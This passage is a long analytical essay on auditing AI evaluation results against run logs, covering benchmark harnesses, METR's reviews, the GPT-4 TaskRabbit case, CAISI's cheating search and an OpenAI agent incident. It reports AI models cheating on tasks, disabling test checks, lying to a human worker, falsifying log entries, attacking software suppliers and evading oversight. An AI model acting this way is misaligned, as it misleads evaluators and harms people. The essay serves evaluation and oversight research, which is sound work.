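It is reasonable to use the Provider Adapter result to judge what Astra can do for customers and the Standard result to compare it with its rivals. But OpenAI's table put Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter beside Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is between Astra's Standard score of 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. That is still a huge improvement. TNW admits that its own launch coverage repeated the unfair comparison. It also reports that Claude Opus 5, listed at 30.2% in OpenAI's table, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

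OpenAI also said it reports the highest score at any reasoning effort. Choosing the highest made little difference here, since the six Provider Adapter scores average 98.3%. An early draft of the announcement gave 98.6%, ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the highest of the six scores.

Several other scores changed after OpenAI published the announcement. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the page. Astra's rate on an internal hallucination test fell from 4.2% to 2%, then returned to 4.2%. The score listed for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath's hardest tier fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. OpenAI's page later listed 87.8% again. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Some changes helped OpenAI's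 rivals, including higher scores for two Anthropic models on a health test.

Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that Astra's system card omits the number of items in the hallucination test. Without that number, readers can't judge whether the drop from 4.2% to 2% was noise. If OpenAI had drawn 200 fresh items each time, chance could easily explain the drop, but with 1,000 the drop would be nearly three standard errors. It also helps to save a dated copy of the published score before a rerun, since it may otherwise be unclear later which number was being checked.

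### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says METR gave Sol over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) published the result under three scoring rules.

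| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting cheating as failure understates Sol's ability if it cheated on tasks it could have done honestly. Counting it as success treats finding the answer key as the same skill as doing the work. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

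METR could have reported only the 11.3-hour estimate and truthfully said that it had followed its usual method. Readers would have seen an interval ending at 40 hours but not the much greater uncertainty about how to count cheating. The trial with eight definitions of bleeding had the same problem. METR published every reading it considered and said that none was a robust measure. It relied on other test scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of existing models.

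Outside evaluations can also be published selectively. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions or tone, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. If a developer used that right, readers might never learn that the evaluation had taken place.

### Reruns of safety tests

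Harnesses affect safety scores too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models on TruthfulQA, a test of whether they repeat common falsehoods. When a harness split the work into pieces and combined the answers, the share of safe responses fell by 1 to 38 points, depending on the model. A model that looks safe in a plain conversation may therefore do much worse inside a product that uses it differently.

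Outsiders can't repeat many safety tests. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model, partly because of a new test that gives a model a difficult or impossible hacking task. Astra never went beyond its authorised target, while Sol, tested without its production safeguards, went beyond its target in 48.2% of cases. OpenAI built this test itself, and several of its other alignment results also come from internal tests.

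One of those results does include the number of tasks tested. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, and Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. Chance is unlikely to explain that difference. But the totals combine different kinds of misbehaviour, and Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did. OpenAI's system card also warns that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

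Astra did better than Sol in OpenAI's tests but worse in a simulation that UK AISI ran with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In the simulation, Astra attacked software suppliers that nobody had asked it to target. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that it completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The tasks were different, so this doesn't disprove OpenAI's result, but it shows that Astra's advantage doesn't hold everywhere. An exact rerun of OpenAI's tests could not have shown this.

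New tasks can also change conclusions about capability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 in 2026. In DeepSeek's own results, the model matched American models that were about two months old, but in CAISI's tests, some of them private, it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI has a national interest in the comparison and used different benchmarks, so its result isn't evidence that DeepSeek misreported a score. DeepSeek may have chosen tests that suited its model, or trained the model on similar problems.

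CAISI measured how often hidden instructions in emails, calendar events and documents could trick an agent running GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, into doing harm. It used one set of tasks to choose the most effective of 31 known attacks, then measured that attack's success rate on another set. This avoids the winner's curse, in which the success rate is overstated because the same results are used to choose the attack and to score it.

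The developer of GLM-5.2 had published no results for this kind of test, so CAISI had nothing to compare its own with. CAISI could find out how easily attackers can hijack the model, but not whether the developer already knew. Reruns have the same limit when a developer publishes the best of ten private variants. A rerun will usually give a lower score, but it can't show that the other nine existed. An outsider who ran the release version of Alder eight times would probably see enough failures to doubt the company's 100%, but someone would have to read the company's run log to learn that it had seen five failures and left them out.

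## Outside readers of developers' evaluation records

Outsiders sometimes see a developer's run logs. Most see only an excerpt that the developer or its testers chose, but a few have searched whole sets of transcripts or questioned a company's staff about how it reached its conclusions.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, included a short account of a test by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. Boing Boing's *GPT-4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023) reports that the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get him to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots). The worker asked, half joking, whether he was talking to a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should hide that it was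 a robot and make up an excuse, then told him it had a vision impairment. Cox's *GPT-4 hired unwitting TaskRabbit worker* quotes the last line of the account: "The human then provides the results."

This shorter account gives the impression that the model hit an obstacle, thought of hiring a human and tricked him into helping. *The TaskRabbit example*, ARC Evals' longer account, includes most of the transcript. There, only the deception appears to be the model's own work.

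| Step | What the short account suggests | What the fuller account shows |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring a worker | The model thought of it | ARC's prompt told the model to hire a human and gave it a TaskRabbit account, a fake name and a debit card |
| Using the website | The model did it alone | A researcher typed and clicked on the model's instructions, and was lenient when they were unclear |
| Asking the worker to solve a CAPTCHA | The model thought of it | The model wrote that it would pass the puzzle to another copy of itself, and a researcher replaced this with a hint that the worker could solve it |
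| Hiding that it was an AI | The model made up an excuse | The same |
| Result | The worker supplied the answer | He did, but the CAPTCHA had expired, and the researcher ended the test |

The short account contains no false statements, but it is misleading. ARC marks one line of the model's reasoning as written by a researcher, and that line comes before the worker asked his question, so the excuse seems to be the model's own. But ARC had given the model the name Mary Brown, so it was already posing as a person on ARC's instructions. ARC also redacted the exact wording of its prompts, so readers can't check whether anything else in them encouraged deception.

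ARC's researchers stepped in when the agent got stuck on something that seemed trivial, because they wanted to explore abilities just beyond the model's reach. They no longer did this in a later study.

The blog essay *Modern-day Ghost Stories* points out that ARC had also disclosed part of this on its original web page, but only in a note that appeared when the reader's cursor hovered over the text. The main text described the model navigating to the TaskRabbit website, while in the note ARC acknowledged that it lacked a good tool for this. Media coverage largely missed the note. If a qualification changes the meaning of a sentence, it should go in the sentence, because people will quote the sentence without the note.

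METR has since asked people not to describe its early work as an audit of GPT-4. It had signed a nondisclosure agreement, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and didn't have the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

### What one example can prove

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at UK AISI (2025) use the TaskRabbit story to criticise research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that a system's developers didn't intend. They compare this research to the attempts to teach apes language before Terrace reviewed his tapes of Nim. They argue that researchers in both fields have relied on striking examples without working out how often such behaviour would occur by chance. They acknowledge that many papers on scheming share their code and transcripts and report percentages, but say that the discussion still tends to centre on cherry-picked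 cases.

They are wrong that the TaskRabbit transcript is not public and that nobody can tell what hints the researcher gave. ARC Evals' account contains the transcript, though, as they say, not the exact prompts. The account shows one hint, which was about returning to the worker, not about lying to him. The transcript otherwise supports their criticism.

Researchers who publish single cases can reply that they are only showing that a behavior is possible, and Summerfield and colleagues quote an example. In one study, a model managing an imaginary stock portfolio received an insider tip while under pressure to make money, and sometimes hid the reason for its trade from its manager. The researchers said they offered the case as "an existence proof" and were not estimating how likely this was in practice.

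The reply is sound against a claim that a model never does something. But what a case proves depends on which steps the model took by itself. The TaskRabbit transcript is good evidence that GPT-4 could write a plausible lie to a stranger in the middle of a task, but not that it could get past a CAPTCHA by hiring somebody, because ARC set the task, a researcher did the browsing and the attempt failed. A reader with only the excerpt would probably believe GPT-4 could do both. The full transcript is therefore as necessary for showing that a model can do something as for estimating how often it does.

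Summerfield and colleagues also distinguish a capability, what a model can do, from a propensity, what it tends to do. In one experiment they discuss, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. This shows that models can underperform on purpose, but not that they would do so without the instruction. We'd also expect this result if models simply follow instructions.

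To measure a propensity, researchers need a count of all the runs and something to compare it with. Summerfield and colleagues accept one claim about cheating at chess because it came with a count. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games, and DeepSeek R1 did in 8%. They object that the study also counted unexpected moves as hacking, since an unexpected move may just be a bad one. For comparison, they suggest repeating a test with a harmless story in place of the alarming one. If a model wavers between two conflicting instructions about shutting itself down, researchers should check whether it wavers in the same way between two instructions about which dessert to recommend.

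Even a rare failure can still be a concern. If a company runs an agent a million times a day, a one-in-a-million failure will happen about once a day. One genuine example of a serious failure is a good reason to search the rest of the logs.

### Searching a whole archive for cheating

Hamin and Edelman carried out such a search in 2025 at CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST. They built an AI tool to look for cheating in the transcripts of CAISI's past evaluations. They say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it, so that its success no longer measures the intended skill.

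| Test | How models cheated | Share of logs with a success due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | at least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | Looked up newer versions of the code | at least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled the checks that their code had to pass | at least 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (security flaws) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw | at least 4.8% |

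The figures are lower bounds because the tool can miss cases. They are also shares of all logs, including failures, so the share of *successes* that came from cheating must be higher. For example, if models had succeeded in 20% of the CVE-Bench runs, 4.8% would be nearly a quarter of the successes. Someone with only the pass-or-fail results would have counted all the successes that came from cheating as ordinary passes.

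CAISI ran these tests itself, so no developer could choose which transcripts it saw. Hamin and Edelman recommend that other evaluators review their own transcripts, close loopholes in their tasks, and agree on what agents may do in each test. If one evaluator allows internet searches and another forbids them, they will classify the same run differently.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

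METR has checked a developer's published argument against some of the private evidence behind it. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to commit sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the report with and without redactions, a draft of its internal critique, sample data from its tests and written answers to questions.

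In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agrees that the risk was low but thinks Anthropic was too confident that the model couldn't hide bad intentions or behave differently when it recognised a test.

The review's most useful result may have been a correction to Anthropic's report. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including one about the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A model trained to avoid writing suspicious reasoning may learn to leave it out while behaving as before, which makes its chain of thought weaker evidence of good behaviour. Anthropic first answered that the amount of this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

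Chan and colleagues had used trial protocols to catch wrong answers from investigators in Copenhagen. METR had less to check Anthropic's answers against. It planned to interview employees who hadn't seen those answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It found no substantial inconsistencies. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used to train the models. It also could not publish the answers to the checklist, so readers have to rely on its judgment of them.

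METR also judged the redactions by how much Anthropic had cut, whether the company's stated reasons were good, whether the cuts balanced its interests with the public's, and whether any mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. It found the cuts small, clearly marked and reasonable. The only ones that affected METR's assessment concerned the growth in computing power and the differences between the two models. Anthropic added some information about both after METR recommended it.

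One of the review's footnotes says that an earlier version listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three and nine. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in the meantime, and METR had found some new ones. Reviews ought to work this way, but a reader of the two final documents sees a better argument than the one Anthropic first made. In 2026 METR dealt with this by publishing separate reviews of the original and revised reports and recommending that people read the review of the original.

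In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment hadn't caught, which suggested there might be more. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

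In May METR was more critical of a section on whether the same model could automate research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how staff used the model, and in its summary counted a missing answer to one question as negative.

A single missing answer can matter when few people are surveyed. Suppose a company asks ten randomly chosen employees whether a model could do their job, and reports that all ten said no. At the usual 95% confidence level, this rules out a true share of "yes" answers above about 26%. If one of the ten never answered and the other nine said no, the limit rises only to 28%. If the missing person would have said yes, it rises to 39%. METR had larger complaints about the actual survey, including its small sample, its framing and how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

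METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field, but still called the published evidence inadequate. I think METR was right to judge the conclusion separately from the published evidence for it. A good outcome doesn't show that the evidence was good at the time, whether for a developer's conclusion or for Dyson's rejection of the Sobral plates.

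### Companies that could withdraw silently

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored these models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made those deployments hard to shut down.

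METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its private information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. This gave METR more independence than it had in some earlier evaluations, which it had to submit to developers for approval.

A company could also withdraw without METR telling anyone, as long as it had not yet approved the release of any private information. It could therefore read its own private report before deciding whether to stay. We have no evidence that any company withdrew, but a report on four companies would look the same whether four had joined or six had joined and two had left after reading unfavorable results. Readers can't tell whether a missing company had unfavorable results to hide, as in Dye's model of managers who may or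 may not have information.

METR offered this option to preserve its working relationships with the companies, and some might have refused to join without it. METR could make a modest improvement by publishing how many companies started, without naming those that left.

The companies could also redact or anonymise private information about themselves. METR put a "redaction summary statement" at the top of the report, saying that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The statement lets readers know whether the reviewers think the cuts matter without revealing what the companies cut. But it depends on the reviewers' judgment. METR says it didn't note the removal of some interesting supporting details because they didn't seem important enough.

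METR admits that it was selective too. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, which is normal editing. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which makes the report less useful to anyone who wants to know which company is most at risk.

### Checking the record of an incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited three researchers to examine its records, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how they selected and checked the transcripts, and what they found in them.

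The researchers had about 285 transcripts for their first two visits. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. It explained this during the second visit, after the researchers asked how it had built the set. This kind of search is good at finding agents that did what OpenAI already knew about, but it can miss agents that took part in some other way. It also makes the chosen agents look more typical than they are.

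For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts under a simpler rule. The agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, so OpenAI searched for every transcript of the relevant test from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

The researchers then tested whether the larger set was complete, using a copy of the message board that OpenAI had not made from the transcripts. The copy contained more than 70,000 messages and files. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But many transcripts had gaps or stopped early, so the researchers estimated that they had a little over 90% of the activity itself.

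Checking the transcripts against the board works for the same reason as comparing trial protocols with articles. An agent missing from the transcripts would leave no trace in them, but its messages would still be on the board. The test can't find agents that never used the board, and a sample of 100 can easily miss a very small gap. The researchers found that some agents had communicated elsewhere, though probably not much. They also thought agents were unlikely to have altered the board before OpenAI copied it, but couldn't rule this out.

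The order of events was harder to establish. Each transcript had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't recover them all with the time and computing power available. The researchers reconstructed approximate times and checked their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. Without this step, they could not have reliably compared when different agents acted, and one of their assigned questions was about the sequence of events.

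About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, so even an unaltered copy of a log can be wrong about what happened.

### AI agents as readers

Three people could not have read these 1,300 transcripts in six days. Many were millions of tokens long. Even if each had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and about 32 years of full-time work for all of them.

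The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues took some time to notice such errors and expect that others remain.

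The AI readers also tended to accept the reasoning in the transcripts they summarised. One summary left out how plainly deceptive an agent's action had been. When the researchers asked a second AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous", as quoted in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

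GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. The researchers saw no case in which it lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed. A second model from a different developer would have been a useful check, because it would have been less likely to make the same mistakes.

Some of the findings depend much more than others on AI readers. The researchers could check the sample of 100 messages by looking for the matching actions. They were less able to guard against badly chosen anecdotes, because an AI reader had often both found and summarised them, and the researchers couldn't always read enough of the transcript to verify the summary.

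### Who controlled the investigation?

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report, but it had agreed to let the researchers describe the scope and terms of their work. It limited the public report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private report had more than 100. The researchers paraphrased others and marked each paraphrase with special brackets. In their redaction summary statement, they say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

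The review's scope drew more criticism than the redactions. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The researchers give 26 June as the formal start, but nearly all their transcripts were from 7 July or later. They couldn't investigate whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how it arose in training or what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. They also couldn't run the main model involved. OpenAI said it had restricted its own researchers' access to the model too.

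According to The Indian Express, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems mattered more. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said AI companies could give outside experts access, since such experts already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

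The researchers wrote that METR depends on good relations with companies and that they had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in. They said these concerns affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. They also praised OpenAI for answering questions openly and for inviting them back twice when the data it first provided proved too limited. OpenAI called the collaboration an important precedent.

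This answer convinces me that what the researchers published was accurate, but it doesn't address Shlegeris's objection, which is about what they weren't allowed to examine. Cotra's own comments in the same article support him. She said that the team's view of the incident changed substantially over the six days, and that they learned some major facts only on the last day. A report written after the two days originally planned would have been honest but seriously incomplete, and nobody knows what a seventh day would have added.

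The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* covers a separate exercise in July and August, in which METR and Redwood got deep access to OpenAI's code and documents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary.

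In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators the same access as an employee. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which staff some of the evaluators speak to and has given each organisation different terms. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms the article quotes come from OpenAI's and the evaluators' own announcements.

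thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo's agreement has some good rules on publication. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something it can't establish independently, Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

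| Review | The developer's control over publication | What reviewers could say about cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage report, 2025 | Anthropic checked METR's review before publication and changed nothing | METR judged the redactions to Anthropic's report in public |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, 2026 | Companies could redact their private information or withdraw silently, but not approve the final text | METR noted redactions it thought highly relevant |
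| Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | OpenAI could redact any non-public information | The researchers said whether important information was missing |
| Pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring, 2026 | OpenAI could redact sensitive information from a broad summary | The reviewers couldn't disclose redactions independently |
| Apollo's assessment of OpenAI, agreed in November 2026 | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

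The pilot review gave its reviewers much deeper access than most outsiders get, but its readers know the least about what OpenAI removed, so giving reviewers more access doesn't necessarily give the public more information.

### What reviewers should disclose about their own work

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts to propose a standard list of facts that should accompany any evaluation of an AI system. It recommends that reviewers justify their choices, state their assumptions and acknowledge their limitations throughout. They should also report six kinds of context, most of which Wijk and colleagues supplied for the investigation at OpenAI.

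| Subject | What reviewers should disclose | The August investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Their expertise and background | Three named researchers and their employers |
| What | The scope and purpose of the evaluation | Seven questions, the dates covered and the topics excluded |
| How | Their procedures and how to interpret the results | How they got and checked the transcripts, and the errors of the AI readers |
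| Access and resources | Access to the system, time, computing power and funding | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts, conversations with nine OpenAI researchers, no use of the main model |
| Integrity | How the developer chose them and what they received | No payment, but about $400,000 in computing credits |
| Review | Who checked the work and how to request corrections | OpenAI gave feedback and could redact |

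The last row is a weak point, because feedback from the company under investigation is no substitute for independent review. A developer's right to edit, delay or block a report should also have its own entry. Readers need to know whether the developer used that right. They also need to know that it existed, because reviewers may soften a claim to avoid a dispute.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 against this list, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a comprehensive one. They judged only how fully a report described its methods, so one that admitted and justified having no outside review could get full marks for that item. The average score was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity.

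The omissions were common even among outside evaluators, who could have given most of this information in a paragraph. Seven of the reports came from Apollo, METR and UK AISI. All seven scored 0 for integrity, and only three scored anything for access. Some of the other low scores are easy to excuse, because many of the reports came from developers who tested their own models and so hired no evaluator.

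Reviewers should also list the records they requested but didn't receive, with the developer's reason for each refusal. Wijk and colleagues did some of this when they reported that OpenAI could not supply times for individual actions. Readers can then judge which conclusions depend on the missing records, and the next reviewer knows what to ask for.

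## How to check a reported result against its run log

Reruns and outside reviews can raise doubts about a published result, but a checker who has the run log can often settle them by counting. Suppose the company behind Alder publishes a new safety result: in 300 runs, the release version failed 12 times (4.0%), where a failure means deleting a file without permission. The company lets an outside checker see its log. The check has nine steps:

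1. Restate the claim so that it can be false.
2. Get the list of all runs and account for the planned, completed, failed and excluded ones.
3. Confirm the model version and settings.
4. Recompute the score from the individual outputs.
5. Read a random sample of transcripts.
6. Trace each published excerpt to its full transcript and count similar cases.
7. Put the runs and the company's decisions back in time order.
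8. Compare the log with a record kept by someone else.
9. Publish any discrepancies together with the developer's answer.

The checker needs to get the list of runs before reading the transcripts. Otherwise, they may spend a week on a sample from which the company has removed most of the failures.

### The claim and the list of runs

Nobody can check a statement such as "Alder rarely deletes files without permission", because no count would clearly contradict it. The checker needs a version that specifies the model, the tasks, the settings and the rule for counting a failure. For benchmark scores, Reuel and colleagues trace each number through up to five levels: the family of benchmarks, the composite index (if there is one), the benchmark, the part of it that the developer used, and the scoring rule.

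The company's sentence about Alder has two possible meanings:

- The company has 300 completed runs of the release version, and 12 of them contain a failure.
- The release version fails in about 4% of runs.

The company can defend the narrow claim, but most readers will take away the broad one, so the checker should test both.

The checker then asks for the test plan and the whole folder of logs. The plan was for 340 runs, ten on each of 34 tasks, and the folder contains 340 transcripts. The company had excluded 40 of them as timeouts, which are runs that Alder had not finished when the time limit ran out.

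| Runs | Number | Runs with a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed and published | 300 | 12 | 4.0% |
| Excluded as timeouts | 40 | 15 | 37.5% |
| All | 340 | 27 | 7.9% |

The narrow claim is true, but the failure rate over all runs is 7.9%, nearly twice the published 4%. A 95% confidence interval around 12 in 300 extends from about 2.3% to 6.9%, so even readers who allowed for chance would probably have expected a lower rate.

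A company can lose runs like this without meaning to hide anything. In its worked example, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* removes empty and incomplete runs with one line of code before the analysis begins. The guide says that such decisions should depend on the purpose of the analysis, and the filter may have done little harm in the example, which was meant to find out how often models refused a task. If Alder's engineers had copied that line, and their software had marked timeouts as incomplete, the filter would have removed all 40 runs before anyone looked at them.

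### When is it right to leave out timeouts?

Whether a timed-out run should count depends on what caused the timeout and what the company is claiming. If a server never started and Alder took no action, the run provides no evidence about Alder, and the company should exclude or repeat it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in capability tests. When a provider limits how many requests a tester can send, an agent may stop without reporting the error, and the evaluation software then records a wrong answer. Counting such runs makes the agent look less capable than it is.

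Suppose ten of Alder's 40 timeouts were of this kind. Leaving them out would be correct and would raise the failure rate slightly, to 27 in 330 (8.2%), because none of the ten contained a failure.

A claim about how often Alder deletes files without permission has to include the 15 failures, because the files were gone whether or not Alder later finished the job. The other 25 timeouts are harder to classify, because Alder might have deleted something with more time. Counting them as safe makes 7.9% a low estimate. If all 25 had ended in failure, the rate would be 52 in 340, or 15.3%.

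In a capability test, a timeout should usually count as a failed task if the time limit is part of the test. Excluding it would reward an agent for being slow on tasks it can't do. Testers should also report how often runs timed out. Kirgis and colleagues point out that when most failures come from interrupted runs, a small gain in efficiency can produce a large gain in accuracy, which readers might mistake for a gain in skill.

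The company might answer that overloaded servers caused the timeouts at random. If so, the timed-out runs should contain failures at about the same rate as the completed runs, which would mean one or two failures in 40. At that rate, the probability of 15 or more failures is less than one in a billion.

A more innocent explanation for the difference is that a longer run gives Alder more opportunities to delete something. Suppose the completed runs took 20 minutes on average and the timeouts two hours. The company would then have seen 12 failures in 100 hours of completed runs and 15 in 80 hours of timed-out ones, or 0.12 and 0.19 per hour. Most of the ninefold difference between the two failure rates would come from the length of the runs, and customers would learn more from a rate per hour than from a rate per run.

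A company may also discover a good reason to exclude results only after running the evaluation. Kapoor and colleagues had already run an agent on τ-Bench Airline when they found that the agent's prompt contained real questions from the test. They dropped the agent from their analysis of the benchmark, and reported that they had done so and why. If Alder's company had written "we excluded 40 timeouts, 15 of which contained failures", readers could have calculated the 7.9% themselves.

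### What the log files contain

A checker needs to know which files are original and which are derived from them. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026) describes a real log from UK AISI's Inspect program, a 112-megabyte compressed archive with 45 entries. Forty are samples, one for each problem, and they include the grader's explanations. Four other files contain the start time and settings, a header that names the task and model, the score for every sample, and the averages. That leaves one entry unexplained, which is probably harmless, but a checker should ask about such gaps.

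*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for evaluation results from different programs. Each record lists who ran the test, whether they developed the model, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and the scores. It has separate fields for when the test ran and when the record was created. An optional second file contains the individual answers, and the main record can include that file's row count so a checker can see whether answers are missing.

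Most of the results in their collection come from papers and leaderboards, often without individual answers. Averaged across the 31 source formats, only 23% of entries give the temperature. Conversion can also change a record. If an Inspect log has no score for a sample, the converter computes one by comparing the output with the reference answer. The checker should therefore use the original log when there is one.

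| Tool | What it keeps or shows | What a checker should know |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | An archive for each evaluation, with a file for every sample | The header and averages are summaries, so recompute from the samples |
| Every Eval Ever | Results from many programs in one format | Individual answers are optional |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Model calls, tool calls, settings, token use and cost, grouped by task | Many tasks run at once, so the order of the files may not be the order of events |
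| Docent and Inspect Scout | Search, display and AI analysis of existing logs | They can't find runs that nobody loaded |

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is unusual because its organisers published the logs of all 21,730 runs, which cover nine models and nine benchmarks. So outsiders can do most of this check on its scores without asking permission.

Some agents also start other agents to help them. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) includes communication between agents among the things an agent log needs to record. If a helper deleted a file on Alder's instructions, the main transcript might show only the instruction, and a checker without the helper's log could miss the failure.

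### Model version and settings

The model name in a log's header is weak evidence of which model produced the outputs. In the Qiushi Engine archive, the header lists a preview version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model selected in the engine's web interface. The run itself lists a mock model because Inspect was replaying the work offline. Nothing suggests that the header is wrong, but a checker would need the engine's own records to confirm it.

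The same name can also refer to different models on different days. Kapoor and colleagues report that Together AI, a hosting company, began serving a newer version of DeepSeek R1 under the existing name on the day it was released. They also found that OpenRouter, which forwards requests to other hosts, could by default use a more heavily compressed copy of a model for one call than for the next. The checker should look at the model name, host and date in every transcript, and ask the host about any changes to the model during the test.

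Settings with the same name can differ too. Kapoor and colleagues used a program that translates "high" reasoning effort into 4,096 tokens for Anthropic's models, while OpenAI doesn't publish what "high" means for its models. A checker should record the actual limits where possible, along with the prompt, the temperature, the tools and the time allowed.

If all 340 of Alder's transcripts show the release version, the same host and the same settings, this part of the company's claim is correct, and the checker should say so.

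### Recomputing the score

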